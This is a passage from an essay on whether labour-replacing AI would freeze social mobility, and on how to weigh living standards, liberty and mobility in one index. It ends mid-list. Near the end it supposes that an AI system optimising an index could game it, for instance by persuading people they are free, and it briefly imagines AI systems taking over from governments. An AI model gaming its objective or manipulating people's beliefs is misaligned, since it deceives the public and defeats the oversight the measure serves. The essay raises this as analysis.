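The lottery in the table above gives every child the same chance of reaching every rank, so it scores perfectly on relative mobility. Yet few people would admire a country that chose its surgeons by lottery. When people praise mobility, they usually mean the kind where those who rise have done something to deserve it.

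The British sociologist Michael Young questioned that ideal in *The Rise of the Meritocracy* (1958), a satire that popularized the word "meritocracy". Its narrator, writing in the 2030s, describes a Britain that selects people strictly by merit, defined as intelligence plus effort. At first, clever children of poor parents rise. But they marry one another and raise clever children, until the new elite is nearly as hereditary as the aristocracy it replaced. It is also more arrogant, because its members believe they have earned their place. The people at the bottom have taken the tests repeatedly and can no longer tell themselves that they never had a chance, and they eventually revolt.

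Young's story is fiction, and real selection has never been as accurate as the selection he describes. It still shows a weakness in mobility as a goal, because a country can be very mobile for one generation and the people who rise can become its next ruling class. Even if people kept moving between ranks, life at the bottom could be humiliating.

People who defend mobility can drop the claim that movement is valuable in itself and argue instead that it shows whether opportunity is fair. This is plausible, but the link is loose. Blanden (2015), in *Intergenerational income persistence*, calls it "not clear cut", and Corak notes that a β of zero is not an ideal to aim for. Parents influence their children in ways few people would want to forbid, such as reading to them at bedtime, and children also make their own choices.

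Some researchers therefore try to measure fairness directly. They group people by circumstances they did not choose, such as race, region of birth and their parents' education, and calculate how much of a country's income inequality lies between the groups. The database *Global estimates of opportunity and mobility* does this for 72 countries. The 2026 paper on the database puts the average share at 40.9 per cent, and the database's latest figure for the United States is 41.6 per cent. But the lottery would get a perfect score on this measure too, because the draw does not depend on birth. Anyone who still objects to the lottery must also think that effort or talent should affect the outcome.

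Another defence is that mobility gives people hope. The economists Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed how people with low incomes could reasonably oppose redistribution if they expected that they or their children would rise. But such hope can also persuade people to accept an unequal society in which most of them will never get ahead. Hope can also fade. Corinth and Larrimore cite a Gallup poll from 2022 in which 42 per cent of Americans expected young people to have a better life than their parents, down from 71 per cent in 1999. And when mobility is measured by rank, it shifts hope between people more than it adds to the total, because any chance for people at the bottom to rise is a risk that those above them will fall.

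The best defence of mobility is probably that it keeps the same few families from holding power for ever. Young's elite was dangerous because nobody could remove it. This argument even lends some support to the lottery, and ancient Athens chose most of its officials by lot, partly to stop the powerful from monopolizing public office. But the standard measures of mobility are bad at detecting an entrenched elite. In a country of 50 million people, the same hundred families could own all the AI companies for two centuries without noticeably changing the rank-rank slope, so a researcher worried about power would need to follow the people at the very top.

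### Measuring mobility without wages or new generations

Nearly all the research above depends on earnings and on children taking their parents' places. Labour-replacing AI would take earnings away from most people. If medicine greatly extended life, there might be few children, and people in the best positions might keep them for a century or more. Researchers would need new ways to find out whether anyone could still rise in such a society.

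The elasticity would fail first, because zero has no logarithm. This is already a problem. American tax records for people born in the early 1980s give a β of 0.34 if researchers leave out the children with no income, who are only about 6 per cent of the total. Assigning those children an income of $1,000 raises β to 0.41, and assigning them $1 raises it to 0.62. If 90 per cent of people had no earnings, β would depend almost entirely on such guesses. Counting a public dividend as income would remove the zeros, but if everyone received the same amount and nothing else, they would all be tied and could not be ranked.

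Wealth would be a better basis for ranking people in that economy, since most of the remaining differences in income would come from what people own. Wealth may already be diverging from income. *A study finds escaping your income bracket no longer means building wealth* (Angelo, 2026) reports research suggesting that parents' wealth now matters more than a person's own pay. In Britain, the Resolution Foundation finds that younger people's incomes have grown but describes their wealth as "gloomy". *Intergenerational Mobility using Income Consumption and Wealth* (Fisher and Johnson, 2023) shows that wealth and consumption can be compared across generations, by linking Americans born from the 1950s to the early 1980s to their parents. Comparing wealth would be harder in a long-lived society. If parents lived to 150, their children might inherit nothing until they were over 100, and would look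 poor all that time even if the family paid for everything. Measuring consumption as well would help to correct this.

Researchers can also measure mobility by following the same people through their lives. They could calculate a rank-rank slope between people's ranks today and their ranks 20 years ago. The economist Anthony Shorrocks proposed another method, which compares inequality in a single year with inequality in people's average income over many years. If Ana receives 80 and Ben 20 this year, and they swap next year, each averages 50 and the long-run inequality disappears. If Ana receives 80 and Ben 20 every year, long-run inequality is as large as inequality in a single year. High measured mobility isn't always good, because it may reflect unpredictable incomes, so the results need to be read alongside how secure people are.

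Influence is the hardest to measure and may be the most important if money buys little that people don't already have. One possible indicator is the share of seats in parliament, on the highest courts and on the boards of the largest AI companies held by people who had such a seat 20 years earlier, or by their close relatives. Another is the share of those companies' voting rights that has passed outside the families that controlled the companies 20 years earlier. Official titles can mislead, since a family can keep control through trusts, friends and loyal employees. Researchers would also need to trace whose proposals become law or company policy, and whether people who started without wealth or connections ever get theirs adopted.

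## Can people still rise when their labour has little market value

Paid work has usually been the only way for people born without wealth to get ahead. If AI took away the market value of their labour, they would need another way, and Rudolf Laine's *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (December 2024) argues that they probably wouldn't find one. Laine revised the argument in 2025 for *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series he wrote with Luke Drago. People in the technology industry talk, half in jest, about a "permanent underclass", meaning everyone who fails to get rich before AI takes over the work.

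### Laine's argument

Laine assumes that labour-replacing AI exists. Most people would then lose their wages and the bargaining power that comes from being able to quit or strike.

His second step is that AI would remove the obstacles that now make it hard for rich people and companies to turn money into excellent work. An investor who knows little about engineering struggles to recognize a great engineer, great engineers are rare, and many of them would rather pursue their own project than take a salary. This is why investors give large sums to founders who have talent but little money. With AI, a company could run as many copies of an excellent AI researcher as it could buy chips for, and the copies would work on whatever the company chose. An investment fund could start hundreds of companies run by AI, without human founders.

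Laine concludes that if labour had little market value, people could no longer achieve much more than their starting wealth would predict. He expects science to be one of the first fields where ambitious people lose that chance, because AI improves fastest where answers are easy to check. Thinkers such as Keynes and Rawls gained influence partly because original worldviews were rare, and AI could produce thousands of them. He is less sure about politics, since voters may insist on human politicians and politicians make the rules.

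The fourth step is that governments are unlikely to redistribute much wealth. Laine relies on Walter Scheidel's history of inequality, *The Great Leveler*, which attributes the large past reductions in inequality to total war, revolution, state collapse and plague. Laine adds that in a race to build AI, governments would be trying to attract the owners of capital.

Finally, states would need their citizens less. In recent centuries, governments that educated their people and gave them freedom tended to gain richer economies and stronger armies. They would gain much less if AI did the work and the fighting. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes how the mutual dependence of owners and workers could similarly end. He thinks elites could then have reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income. He presents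 this as a tail risk, an improbable but extremely bad outcome.

Some of these steps could happen long before AI replaced most labour:

| Step | Does it need nearly full replacement of labour? |
|---|---|
| Labour loses its market value | Yes. While people still do part of the work, their wages can rise |
| Money buys results directly | No. It can happen in one field at a time |
| People cannot outdo their starting wealth | Yes. A single large, well-paid field that still needed people would offer a way up |
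| Governments do not level wealth | No. This rests on history and on competition for capital |
| States need their citizens less | Partly. Oil states already rely little on taxing wages, but they still need human soldiers and officials |

The third step matters most for social mobility, and it is one of the two that need nearly full replacement.

Laine's best case is a country like Norway, but much richer, more unequal and "unprecedentedly static". Everyone lives well on the income from AI, as Norwegians benefit from oil, but people without capital can compete only for status among people they know. In a worse case, the owners of AI become a permanent aristocracy. Norway itself has some of the highest relative mobility Corak found, so a large shared income from a natural resource does not by itself prevent mobility, although most Norwegian adults also have jobs.

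### A model of wealth without wages

A simple model illustrates what would happen to wealth if Laine were right about work. Nobody earns a wage, and every household gets the same return on its wealth and saves the same share of that return. If wealth grows by 5 per cent a year after spending, a household with 1 million and a household with 10,000 will both have about 11 times as much after 50 years, so the first will still be 100 times as rich as the second. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a reason to expect equal returns: everyone would have an equally good AI investment adviser.

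A hundredfold gap in wealth is realistic. In the speech *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) reports that the poorer half of American households hold less than 3 per cent of the country's wealth and the richest tenth hold 59 per cent. The average household in the richest tenth therefore has at least 98 times as much as the average household in the poorer half. Barr is a governor of the US Federal Reserve, but the opinions in the speech, given on 14 July 2026, are his own.

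Now suppose the government takes 2 per cent of every household's wealth each year and shares the money out equally. If x is a household's wealth divided by the average, and x′ is the same ratio a year later, then:

x′ − 1 = 0.98 × (x − 1)

Each household's distance from the average shrinks by 2 per cent a year, so it halves in about 34 years. Economic growth does not affect this, because it raises everyone's wealth in the same proportion. With Barr's figures as the starting point, and 3 per cent as the share of the poorer half, average wealth in each group changes as follows:

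| Wealth relative to the national average | At the start | After 34 years | After 69 years | After 103 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest tenth | 5.9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Next 40 per cent | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Poorer half | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Richest tenth compared with poorer half | 98 times | 6.5 times | 2.9 times | 1.8 times |

After a century, the tax has made the country far more equal, but no household has overtaken another. OpenAI's proposed wealth fund would also produce equality without mobility. Still, a low rank matters much less to a family when the top is only 1.8 times richer than the bottom.

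People in the model can change places only if something other than starting wealth, such as luck, makes their fortunes differ. Suppose each household's return varies independently from year to year, typically by about 10 percentage points. After 50 years without the tax, a household has a 46 per cent chance of having overtaken one that began 10 per cent richer. The chance falls to about 1 per cent if the other household began ten times richer, and to about two in a million if it began a hundred times richer. The tax therefore helps mobility indirectly, by narrowing the gaps that luck has to close. If AI advisers put everyone into the same investments, households' returns would hardly differ, so luck would rarely change their order.

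People can also rise by saving, but slowly. If a poor household lived on a public dividend and reinvested its whole annual return of 5 per cent, while a household a hundred times richer let its wealth grow by only 2 per cent a year, catching up would take about 160 years. Alexander imagines an economy in which investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who saved half of a $50,000 basic income would then have $25 million a year later. But people born later could never catch up with those who started saving first, so date of birth would help determine a person's rank.

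Large families can also break up fortunes. If rich parents had four children and poor parents had two, a hundredfold gap would disappear after about seven generations of equal inheritance. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander doubts that this would matter much, because some rich people would keep their fortunes whole and might also stop dying. He puts more hope in governments, because he thinks voters who tolerate great fortunes now, while capitalism drives growth, might tax them heavily if the owners were immortal and nobody else had a job.

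### New bottlenecks

Some critics accept that AI will replace labour but deny that society will become static. They argue that when one thing becomes cheap, advantage passes to whoever controls the next scarce thing. If AI made talent abundant, the scarce things might be electricity, chip factories or rare minerals, and their owners need not be today's richest people. Earlier elites, such as Roman emperors and medieval lords, also thought their position was secure, and they lost it. More recently, Nvidia started out making graphics chips for video games and became one of the world's most valuable companies because AI developers needed its products.

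Richer companies don't always beat newcomers, either. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, and Google had far more money and data than OpenAI, but OpenAI released ChatGPT before Google had a rival chatbot on the market. Laine would answer that newcomers win because they have talent that money cannot buy, and that AI would end this advantage. He may overestimate how much talent explains their success. Large companies also fail because their owners pursue the wrong goals or protect an old product, and cheap AI labour would not necessarily fix either problem.

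If the reply is right, the ranking among owners of capital is less likely to be permanent. People who own nothing would still gain little, because power stations and chip factories are also capital. In the model, bottlenecks make returns unequal, but a household needs something to invest before it can earn an unusually high return. The exception would be a bottleneck that ordinary people control together, such as a town's permission to build a data centre.

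### More leverage for people without capital

AI already gives people without money some services they used to have to pay for. A person in a dispute with a large company can use a chatbot to answer paperwork that once required a team of lawyers. In *The only Permanent Underclass are the ones who believe it is permanent*, the software writer swyx argues that AI increases class mobility because people can learn English or programming, or start an online business, more easily than ever. He expects the gaps between people to widen, but thinks initiative will matter more than intelligence in deciding who rises.

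Barr presents a version of this as one of two possible futures. He describes an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing assignments by 40 per cent and raised the quality of their work by 18 per cent. Those who had done worst without AI improved the most. In the other future, a few AI companies dominate the market and most of the returns go to their owners. He declines to predict which is more likely.

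Laine agrees that AI has made it easier to start a company, but he and swyx differ over how long this will last. A tool helps its user to rise while her own contribution is still scarce and her rivals use the tool less well. Once AI can also supply the initiative, a rival who can afford to run a thousand times as many copies has the advantage. AI use is already lower among workers with less education, who have further to rise. In a Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43 per cent of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10 per cent of those with a high school education or less.

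Even if the opportunity is temporary, it could matter a great deal. Someone who built up some capital while she could still earn money from her work would enter the later economy in a higher position, which her children might keep.

### Human-made goods and status

Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, but people still follow human champions and ignore most games between machines. Audiences may also keep caring who wrote a song or ran a race. If AI makes other things cheap, people might spend a growing share of their income on what only people can provide, including care and conversation. Laine doubts this and asks why anyone would care what a stranger does when AI is better at everything.

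Chess suggests that he is too pessimistic, but very few people can become famous. If 5,000 athletes and artists became rich in a country of 50 million, they would be one person in ten thousand. Care and teaching could employ far more people. But if they provided enough well-paid jobs, human labour would have kept its market value, and Laine's first assumption would be false. The reply is therefore strongest as a reason to doubt that AI will ever fully replace labour.

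People can also compete for status without money, as players in a chess club do. This competition can make life interesting and let people earn respect. Whether rising in this way counts as social mobility depends on what it brings outside the club, such as influence over public decisions.

### No safe top

In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, the software developer Borretti thinks that even the owners of AI companies would lose their position, because their wealth consists of legal claims that the state decides whether to enforce. Today a state that seizes companies harms itself, because the people who run them stop investing and working hard, but AI systems would keep working for whoever took over. In a war, Borretti argues, a government would take the companies from owners who contributed nothing to them. Officials would then lose control too, because states that left decisions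 to faster AI systems would defeat states that waited for people.

Borretti's argument has many steps, and he admits that he cannot prove the first, that AI will be able to replace all human labour. He also recognizes that much of the argument depends on his assumption that the rich have little political power. But owners fund campaigns and know ministers, and many officials own shares, so a government might protect property long after it had stopped being useful.

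If Borretti is right, buying shares in an AI company will not secure a family's position forever. But that would not help anyone else rise. If governments took over the companies, politicians and generals would be at the top, and people would rise through the state. If AI systems then took over from the government, no human could reach the top.

### Countries that cannot catch up

The same problem may arise between countries. Only a few companies, mostly American, build the most capable AI. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that US citizens have protections that foreigners lack. Americans can vote for a government that taxes or regulates those companies, and the tax revenue pays for their public services. Laine argues that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to non-citizens. He also expects less immigration, because rich countries admit many migrants for their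 work. The result could resemble a caste system based on country of birth.

People in Leicht's "periphery" are not poor by today's standards. They grow healthier and richer, but more slowly than people in the leading countries, and they have little say over what those countries do. When Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to a powerful Mythos model in April 2026, the first list included no company or government outside the United States. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start.

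A short, constant delay would not leave a country far behind. If AI made the leading economy grow by 20 per cent a year, a country that was always two months late would have an economy only about 3 per cent smaller than if it had kept up. A difference in growth rates matters much more. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 10 per cent a year and the other by 3 per cent, the first would be about seven times as large after 30 years. Short delays are most dangerous in direct contests such as cyberattacks and financial trading, where having the second-best AI may mean losing.

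Leicht warns middle-sized economies against shutting out American AI and building weaker versions of their own. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later competed abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time. He suggests that countries offer sites and electricity for data centres in return for guaranteed access, and that they specialize in things the AI economy will need. The Dutch company ASML makes machines essential for producing chips, and Germany and Japan have skilled manufacturers. He accepts that no such advantage is permanent.

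Countries without these assets would find it harder. Many poor countries that caught up with richer ones began by exporting goods made with cheap labour, and that labour would be worth little if robots cost even less.

### Early evidence from entry-level jobs

Labour-replacing AI doesn't exist yet, so nobody can test Laine's argument directly, but researchers can study entry-level jobs, which are the first step up for many people without capital. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the American payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. It divides occupations into fifths by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and follows employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026.

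Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks, and were not apparent where people mainly used it to assist their own work.

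Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and took account of other differences between them:

| Differences taken into account | Shortfall in young workers' employment |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9% |
| Remote work | 15.2% |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1% |
| Remote work, degrees and exposure to interest rates | 8.0%, not statistically significant |

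Education makes the largest difference, but its role is hard to interpret. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also affect them most because it is good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education would remove part of AI's effect. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work explains the fall in the junior share of hiring better than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so they may prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are largely the ones AI can help with, and the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. They examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia between 2017 and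 2025. AI exposure and remote work predicted similar falls in the junior share when the researchers analysed them separately. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

Timing also supports the remote-work explanation. The Harvard economist David Deming says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline in junior hiring seemed to start about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to roughly their relative position before the pandemic, and that the gap has kept widening since. Their estimate hardly changes when they adjust for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. But the two studies measure different things. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track how many young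 people have jobs, up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler track the share of new hiring that goes to juniors, up to 2025.

Other evidence gives more support to the sceptics. The economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in occupations suited to remote work, but no consistent harm in those exposed to AI (Temple University, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen among young Americans both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less likely to work in exposed jobs. Remote work and AI may also both be responsible. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work made junior jobs easier to hand to AI by splitting them into separate, routine tasks.

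Even if AI explained the whole gap, its effect on social mobility would be unclear, because the payroll data do not identify the young workers' parents. Many of the exposed jobs go to graduates, who are more likely to come from well-off families, so losing those jobs could lower the income rank of some people from those families. But if employers filled the remaining vacancies through personal connections, graduates from poor families would lose the most. Researchers would need to link payroll records to parents' incomes to find out.

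## Combining the three into one judgement

A future can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so anyone who wants an overall verdict needs a rule for combining the scores. The choice of rule can decide which future looks best. Suppose researchers have measured three imagined worlds and agreed on scores from 0 to 1:

| World | Standard of living | Individual liberty | Social mobility |
|---|---|---|---|
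| A: rich, free and static | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B: a comfortable autocracy | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| C: a middling liberal democracy | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Five simple rules produce these results:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.60 | A, C, B |
| Geometric mean | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 | C, A, B |
| Worst score | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | C, then A and B tied |
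| Average with weights of 0.6 for living standards and 0.2 each for liberty and mobility | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.56 | A, B, C |
| Liberty floor of 0.5, then standard of living | 0.95 | Excluded | 0.5 | A, C |

A comes first under three rules and C under two. The autocracy never comes first, but it beats the democracy once living standards carry 60 per cent of the weight.

### What each rule assumes

The plain average gives a point on each criterion the same value, however much of each a society already has. B's rulers could take away the last 0.1 of liberty and keep the average unchanged by adding 0.1 to mobility. Anyone who uses this rule is claiming that enough of one good can fully compensate for losing another.

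Unequal weights still allow a gain in one measure to offset a loss in another, but at a different rate. With weights of 0.6 for living standards and 0.2 for liberty, a one-point gain in living standards offsets a three-point loss of liberty.

The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so a 1 per cent loss on one criterion cancels a 1 per cent gain on another. A gain of a given size therefore counts most on the criterion with the lowest score. In B, raising liberty from 0.10 to 0.11 would justify cutting living standards from 0.95 to about 0.86. The rule still allows trade-offs, but as a score approaches zero, offsetting a further loss takes much larger gains elsewhere, and no gain can make up for a score of zero. The country where the girl from the twentieth family lives has no relative mobility, so its total would be zero, the same as that of a country of starving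 prisoners, which few people would accept.

When a country is judged by its worst score, higher scores on the other measures cannot compensate for it. Making country A freer or richer would not raise its total, because its lowest score is for social mobility. This rule also treats 0.1 as equally bad on every scale, so a country where nobody changes rank gets the same total as one where the police arrest critics, if the lowest score in each is 0.1.

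These three unweighted rules belong to one family, the general means:

M = ((x₁^p + x₂^p + x₃^p) / 3)^(1/p)

The x's are the three scores. Setting p to 1 gives the plain average, letting p approach 0 gives the geometric mean, and letting it fall without limit gives the lowest of the three. The lower p is, the more the low scores count. C overtakes A when p falls to about 0.88, so a slight preference for balance changes the winner.

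A world that falls below a floor on liberty fails, however well it scores on the other two criteria. Under the rule in the table, liberty above the floor doesn't improve a world's ranking, so a world scoring 0.5 on liberty and 0.96 on living standards would beat A. A floor also turns a small difference into a large one, since a country at 0.49 fails and one at 0.51 passes. Somebody has to decide which criteria get floors, and that choice can change the result, since a floor of 0.2 for mobility would exclude A.

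### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which has ranked countries by health, education and income since 1990. The index converts each into a score between 0 and 1 and gives the three equal weight. It was the plain average of the scores until 2010, when it became their geometric mean.

UNDP's *Training Material for Producing National Human Development Reports* (2015) explains that the plain average treated the three as perfect substitutes, so an equal rise in income could cancel out a fall in health. Scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have the same plain average as three scores of 0.5, but their geometric mean is 0.36. UNDP prefers the geometric mean for a moral reason: it defines human development as the freedom to live long, healthy *and* creative lives, and having one of these does not make up for lacking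 the others.

The new formula had only a moderate effect on the rankings, because many countries have fairly similar scores on all three dimensions, so the two means are almost equal. Argentina's scores in the 2014 index, for example, were 0.87, 0.78 and 0.78, which give 0.81 by either method. The imagined worlds have much more uneven scores. If AI made countries rich without increasing liberty or social mobility, their scores could become uneven too, and the formula would matter more.

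The economist Martin Ravallion objected that the new index contained trade-offs nobody had defended. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011), he calculated how much extra income per person would keep a country's index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. The amount was 51 cents a year in Zimbabwe, the poorest country, and about $9,000 in the richest countries.

The formula behind these figures is short. If Y is income per person, L is life expectancy, and Y₀ and L₀ are the lowest values on their scales, then:

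value of a year of life = Y × log(Y / Y₀) / (L − L₀)

Zimbabwe's income was about $176, barely above the scale's minimum of $163, and its life expectancy was 47, against a minimum of 20. At these values, a year of life expectancy counted for as much as about 50 cents of income. Because Zimbabwe's income score was almost zero, the geometric mean gave small changes in income far more weight than changes in the other components. A government could have let life expectancy fall by a year, raised incomes by a dollar, and still improved its score.

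Ravallion's *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012) argued that the index valued extra schooling at many times its economic return. NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) objected that the change of formula marked down countries with low scores, which are disproportionately in sub-Saharan Africa.

Ravallion proposed a replacement index. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* found that its trade-offs were more sensible than the HDI's, but its rankings were less sensible. The economist Marc Fleurbaey defended the idea behind the change in *On Human Development Indicators* (2019). He argues that balanced development is worth rewarding because the dimensions partly complement one another, and that rewarding it need not weaken the priority given to lives in poor countries.

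Ravallion's objection applies to the three criteria as well. Imagine a poor but free country that scores 0.05 on standard of living, 0.8 on liberty and 0.5 on social mobility. Under the geometric mean, raising its standard of living by 0.01 would make up for cutting liberty from 0.8 to 0.67. The rule would therefore protect liberty much less in a poor democracy than in a rich autocracy.

### Rawls's priority of liberty

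Rawls wanted to rule out giving up basic liberties for other gains, at least once a society has reached a certain level of development. In *Rawls’s Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, Taylor quotes the short form of this *priority of liberty*, which is that basic liberties "can be restricted only for the sake of liberty". Philosophers call this a lexical order because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

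In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, Rawls (1981) says the rule protects particular liberties, including freedom of thought and conscience, political rights, freedom of association, the integrity of the person and the rule of law. It gives no special status to "liberty as such", so an overall liberty score of 0.8 would not satisfy Rawls if the missing 0.2 were the right to vote. A government may regulate speech, for example by deciding who talks first at a meeting, but may not ban a political doctrine. Nor may it take the vote from people because they might block policies that help the economy grow. The rule holds even when the same people would gain the wealth and lose the liberty, so the comfort of B's citizens would not justify their autocracy.

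Rawls never gave an income level at which the priority of liberty begins. He said it applies under "reasonably favorable conditions", when a society could establish the basic liberties and let people exercise them fully if it had the political will. These conditions depend on the society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its level of economic development, which "need not be especially high". He took it as evident that the United States met them in 1981.

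Rawls (1999) makes the same point in *A Theory of Justice* when he discusses saving. He argues that each generation has a duty to save only until society can afford just institutions, which may happen while average income is still modest. Beyond some point, he thought, more wealth was likely to be a hindrance. He also holds that a society that has not yet reached favourable conditions may restrict liberties only as far as necessary to bring about the conditions in which everyone can have them. Growth alone therefore does not excuse a poor dictatorship, and a society made rich by AI could not justify restricting liberties on these grounds at all.

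In the first edition of the book, as quoted in a Pomona College course handout, Rawls argued that extra wealth matters less as conditions improve, while people's interest in liberty grows. He later relied more on the argument that people behind the veil of ignorance would want to remain able to change their religion or aims, so they would not gamble with the liberties that make this possible.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that the choice was so clear. In a passage quoted in another Pomona College handout, he compares the worst positions with and without the priority rule. Without it, the worst-off person longs to use the liberties that society has given up and cares nothing for the wealth gained in return. With it, the worst-off person is at the bottom of a society just rich enough for the rule to apply, and would gladly give up political liberties for more prosperity. A poor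 person in C might prefer B for this reason. Rawls can answer that losing equal citizenship would publicly mark people as inferior, but the poor person may reasonably reply that poverty does too.

The liberty floor in the table is simpler than Rawls's ordering, which puts basic liberties first, fair equality of opportunity second, and economic gains, which must benefit the worst-off, third. A and C are tied on liberty, so if the mobility score is a fair guide to opportunity, which is uncertain, C ranks above A whatever their living standards. But Rawls also argued that in a just society people's self-respect would rest on equal citizenship rather than their place in the distribution of income, which softens the case against A.

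### Flourishing as an objective for AI

In August 2026, two researchers at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and a co-author from the consulting firm WTW proposed a combined score for judging AI itself. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, want companies and governments to ask whether AI makes lives better, as well as whether it raises output or profit. Their "flourishing metrics" have six components:

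- physical well-being, such as healthy life expectancy and access to care
- emotional well-being, such as life satisfaction and psychological distress
- financial well-being, such as savings, debt and housing security
- relational well-being, such as loneliness, trust and civic participation
- spiritual well-being, meaning purpose, hope and connection to something larger, with or without religion
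- planetary well-being, such as clean air, biodiversity and a stable climate

Liberty and social mobility are not among the six components. Some components include parts of liberty, as financial well-being does with "meaningful economic choice", but a comfortable autocracy with good hospitals, close families and clean rivers might still do well on all six.

The combined score, F, is a weighted average of the components. Dividing the change in F by the resources spent gives the "return on flourishing". This ratio can favour small projects. An app that raised F by 0.001 for $1 million would have twice the return of a health service that raised it by 0.1 for $200 million.

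Ruan and colleagues also suggest building F into what AI systems try to achieve:

R = αΠ + βF

Here Π is profit, engagement or output, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant, so that flourishing becomes the main objective. Whether flourishing becomes the main objective depends on the units of Π and F. Suppose F runs from 0 to 1, Π is profit in millions of dollars, α is 0.01 and β is 0.99. An extra $100 million of profit then adds 1 to R, which is more than the 0.99 the system could gain by raising F from 0 to 1.

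A weighted average also lets gains in one component hide losses in another, as Ruan and colleagues recognize. They would therefore approve an AI project only if it met five conditions:

1. Total flourishing rises compared with what would have happened without the project.
2. No important component falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
3. No group that the project substantially affects suffers an unacceptable loss.
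4. The result holds up under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
5. The project does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

In one hypothetical example, a company's AI raises output by 15 per cent and cuts errors by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the project before expanding it.

These conditions are the most useful part of the proposal, but the formula for R leaves them out. An AI system that maximized only R could push a component below its threshold whenever profit or another component rose enough to offset the loss. Ruan and colleagues say that the measure is not ready to be used as a reward function by itself, and that nobody has yet calibrated the weights or tested the framework in the field.

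### Checking a ranking

A careful assessor would first vary the weights. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, the weighted average would put A first in 38 per cent of cases, B in 32 per cent and C in 30 per cent. For example, the autocracy comes first with weights of 0.6 for living standards, 0.1 for liberty and 0.3 for mobility. A weighted geometric mean puts C first in 53 per cent of cases, but still puts B first in 24 per cent. The assessor can't settle the comparison by weighting unless people can defend a fairly narrow range of weights.

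The scores and scales need the same treatment. If A's mobility were 0.05 instead of 0.1, A would no longer lead C on the plain average. Or suppose AI made people so much richer that researchers doubled the top of the scale for living standards, halving every world's score on it. The plain average would then put C ahead of A, by 0.52 to 0.46, although nobody's life had changed. The geometric mean would keep the same order, because every total would fall by the same proportion. Changing the bottom of a scale, however, can alter both rankings.

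Assessors should also publish the three scores beside the total. A reader who sees only the totals, 0.62 and 0.60, might think A and C are similar. The separate scores show that choosing A means accepting a static society in return for wealth. They also let a reader who dislikes the assessor's rule apply another.

The three scores are national averages, so assessors should also look at the worst-off group. A's liberty score of 0.8 could mean that nine people in ten score 0.88 and the other tenth, who are persecuted, score 0.08. UNDP recommends calculating the HDI for separate groups as if each were a country, and reports that the richest fifth of Bolivians would rank 97 places above the poorest fifth. Assessors also need to know whether the same people do worst on all three measures, because the averages can be the same whether one group is poor and another unfree or a single group is both.

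The last check is whether a measure will stay reliable after publication. According to *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. Sickness absence may be a reasonable guide to workers' health when nobody is trying to reduce it. But if managers earn bonuses for reducing it, they can make sick leave harder to take, and absence will fall even as workers get sicker.

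A combined index gives officials another way to cheat, because they can work on whichever score is easiest to raise. C's government could catch up with A on the plain average by adding 0.1 to living standards while letting liberty fall by 0.05. An AI system whose objective was the index might find methods that officials would never think of. For instance, if the index included surveys of how free people feel, the system could persuade people that they were free.

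Assessors can make the scores harder to game by having an independent body collect the data and by keeping some indicators out of the target. If people report feeling freer while more journalists leave the country, the body should investigate before anyone gets credit for the higher liberty score.

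## How to tell a dystopia

Scores on the three criteria describe a society at one moment, but a dystopia is also a society whose people are stuck in it. A famine or a military coup can push millions of people below a floor and be over within ten years. Three questions turn the working definition of a dystopia into a test:

1. Which floor are people living below?
2. How many people are below it?
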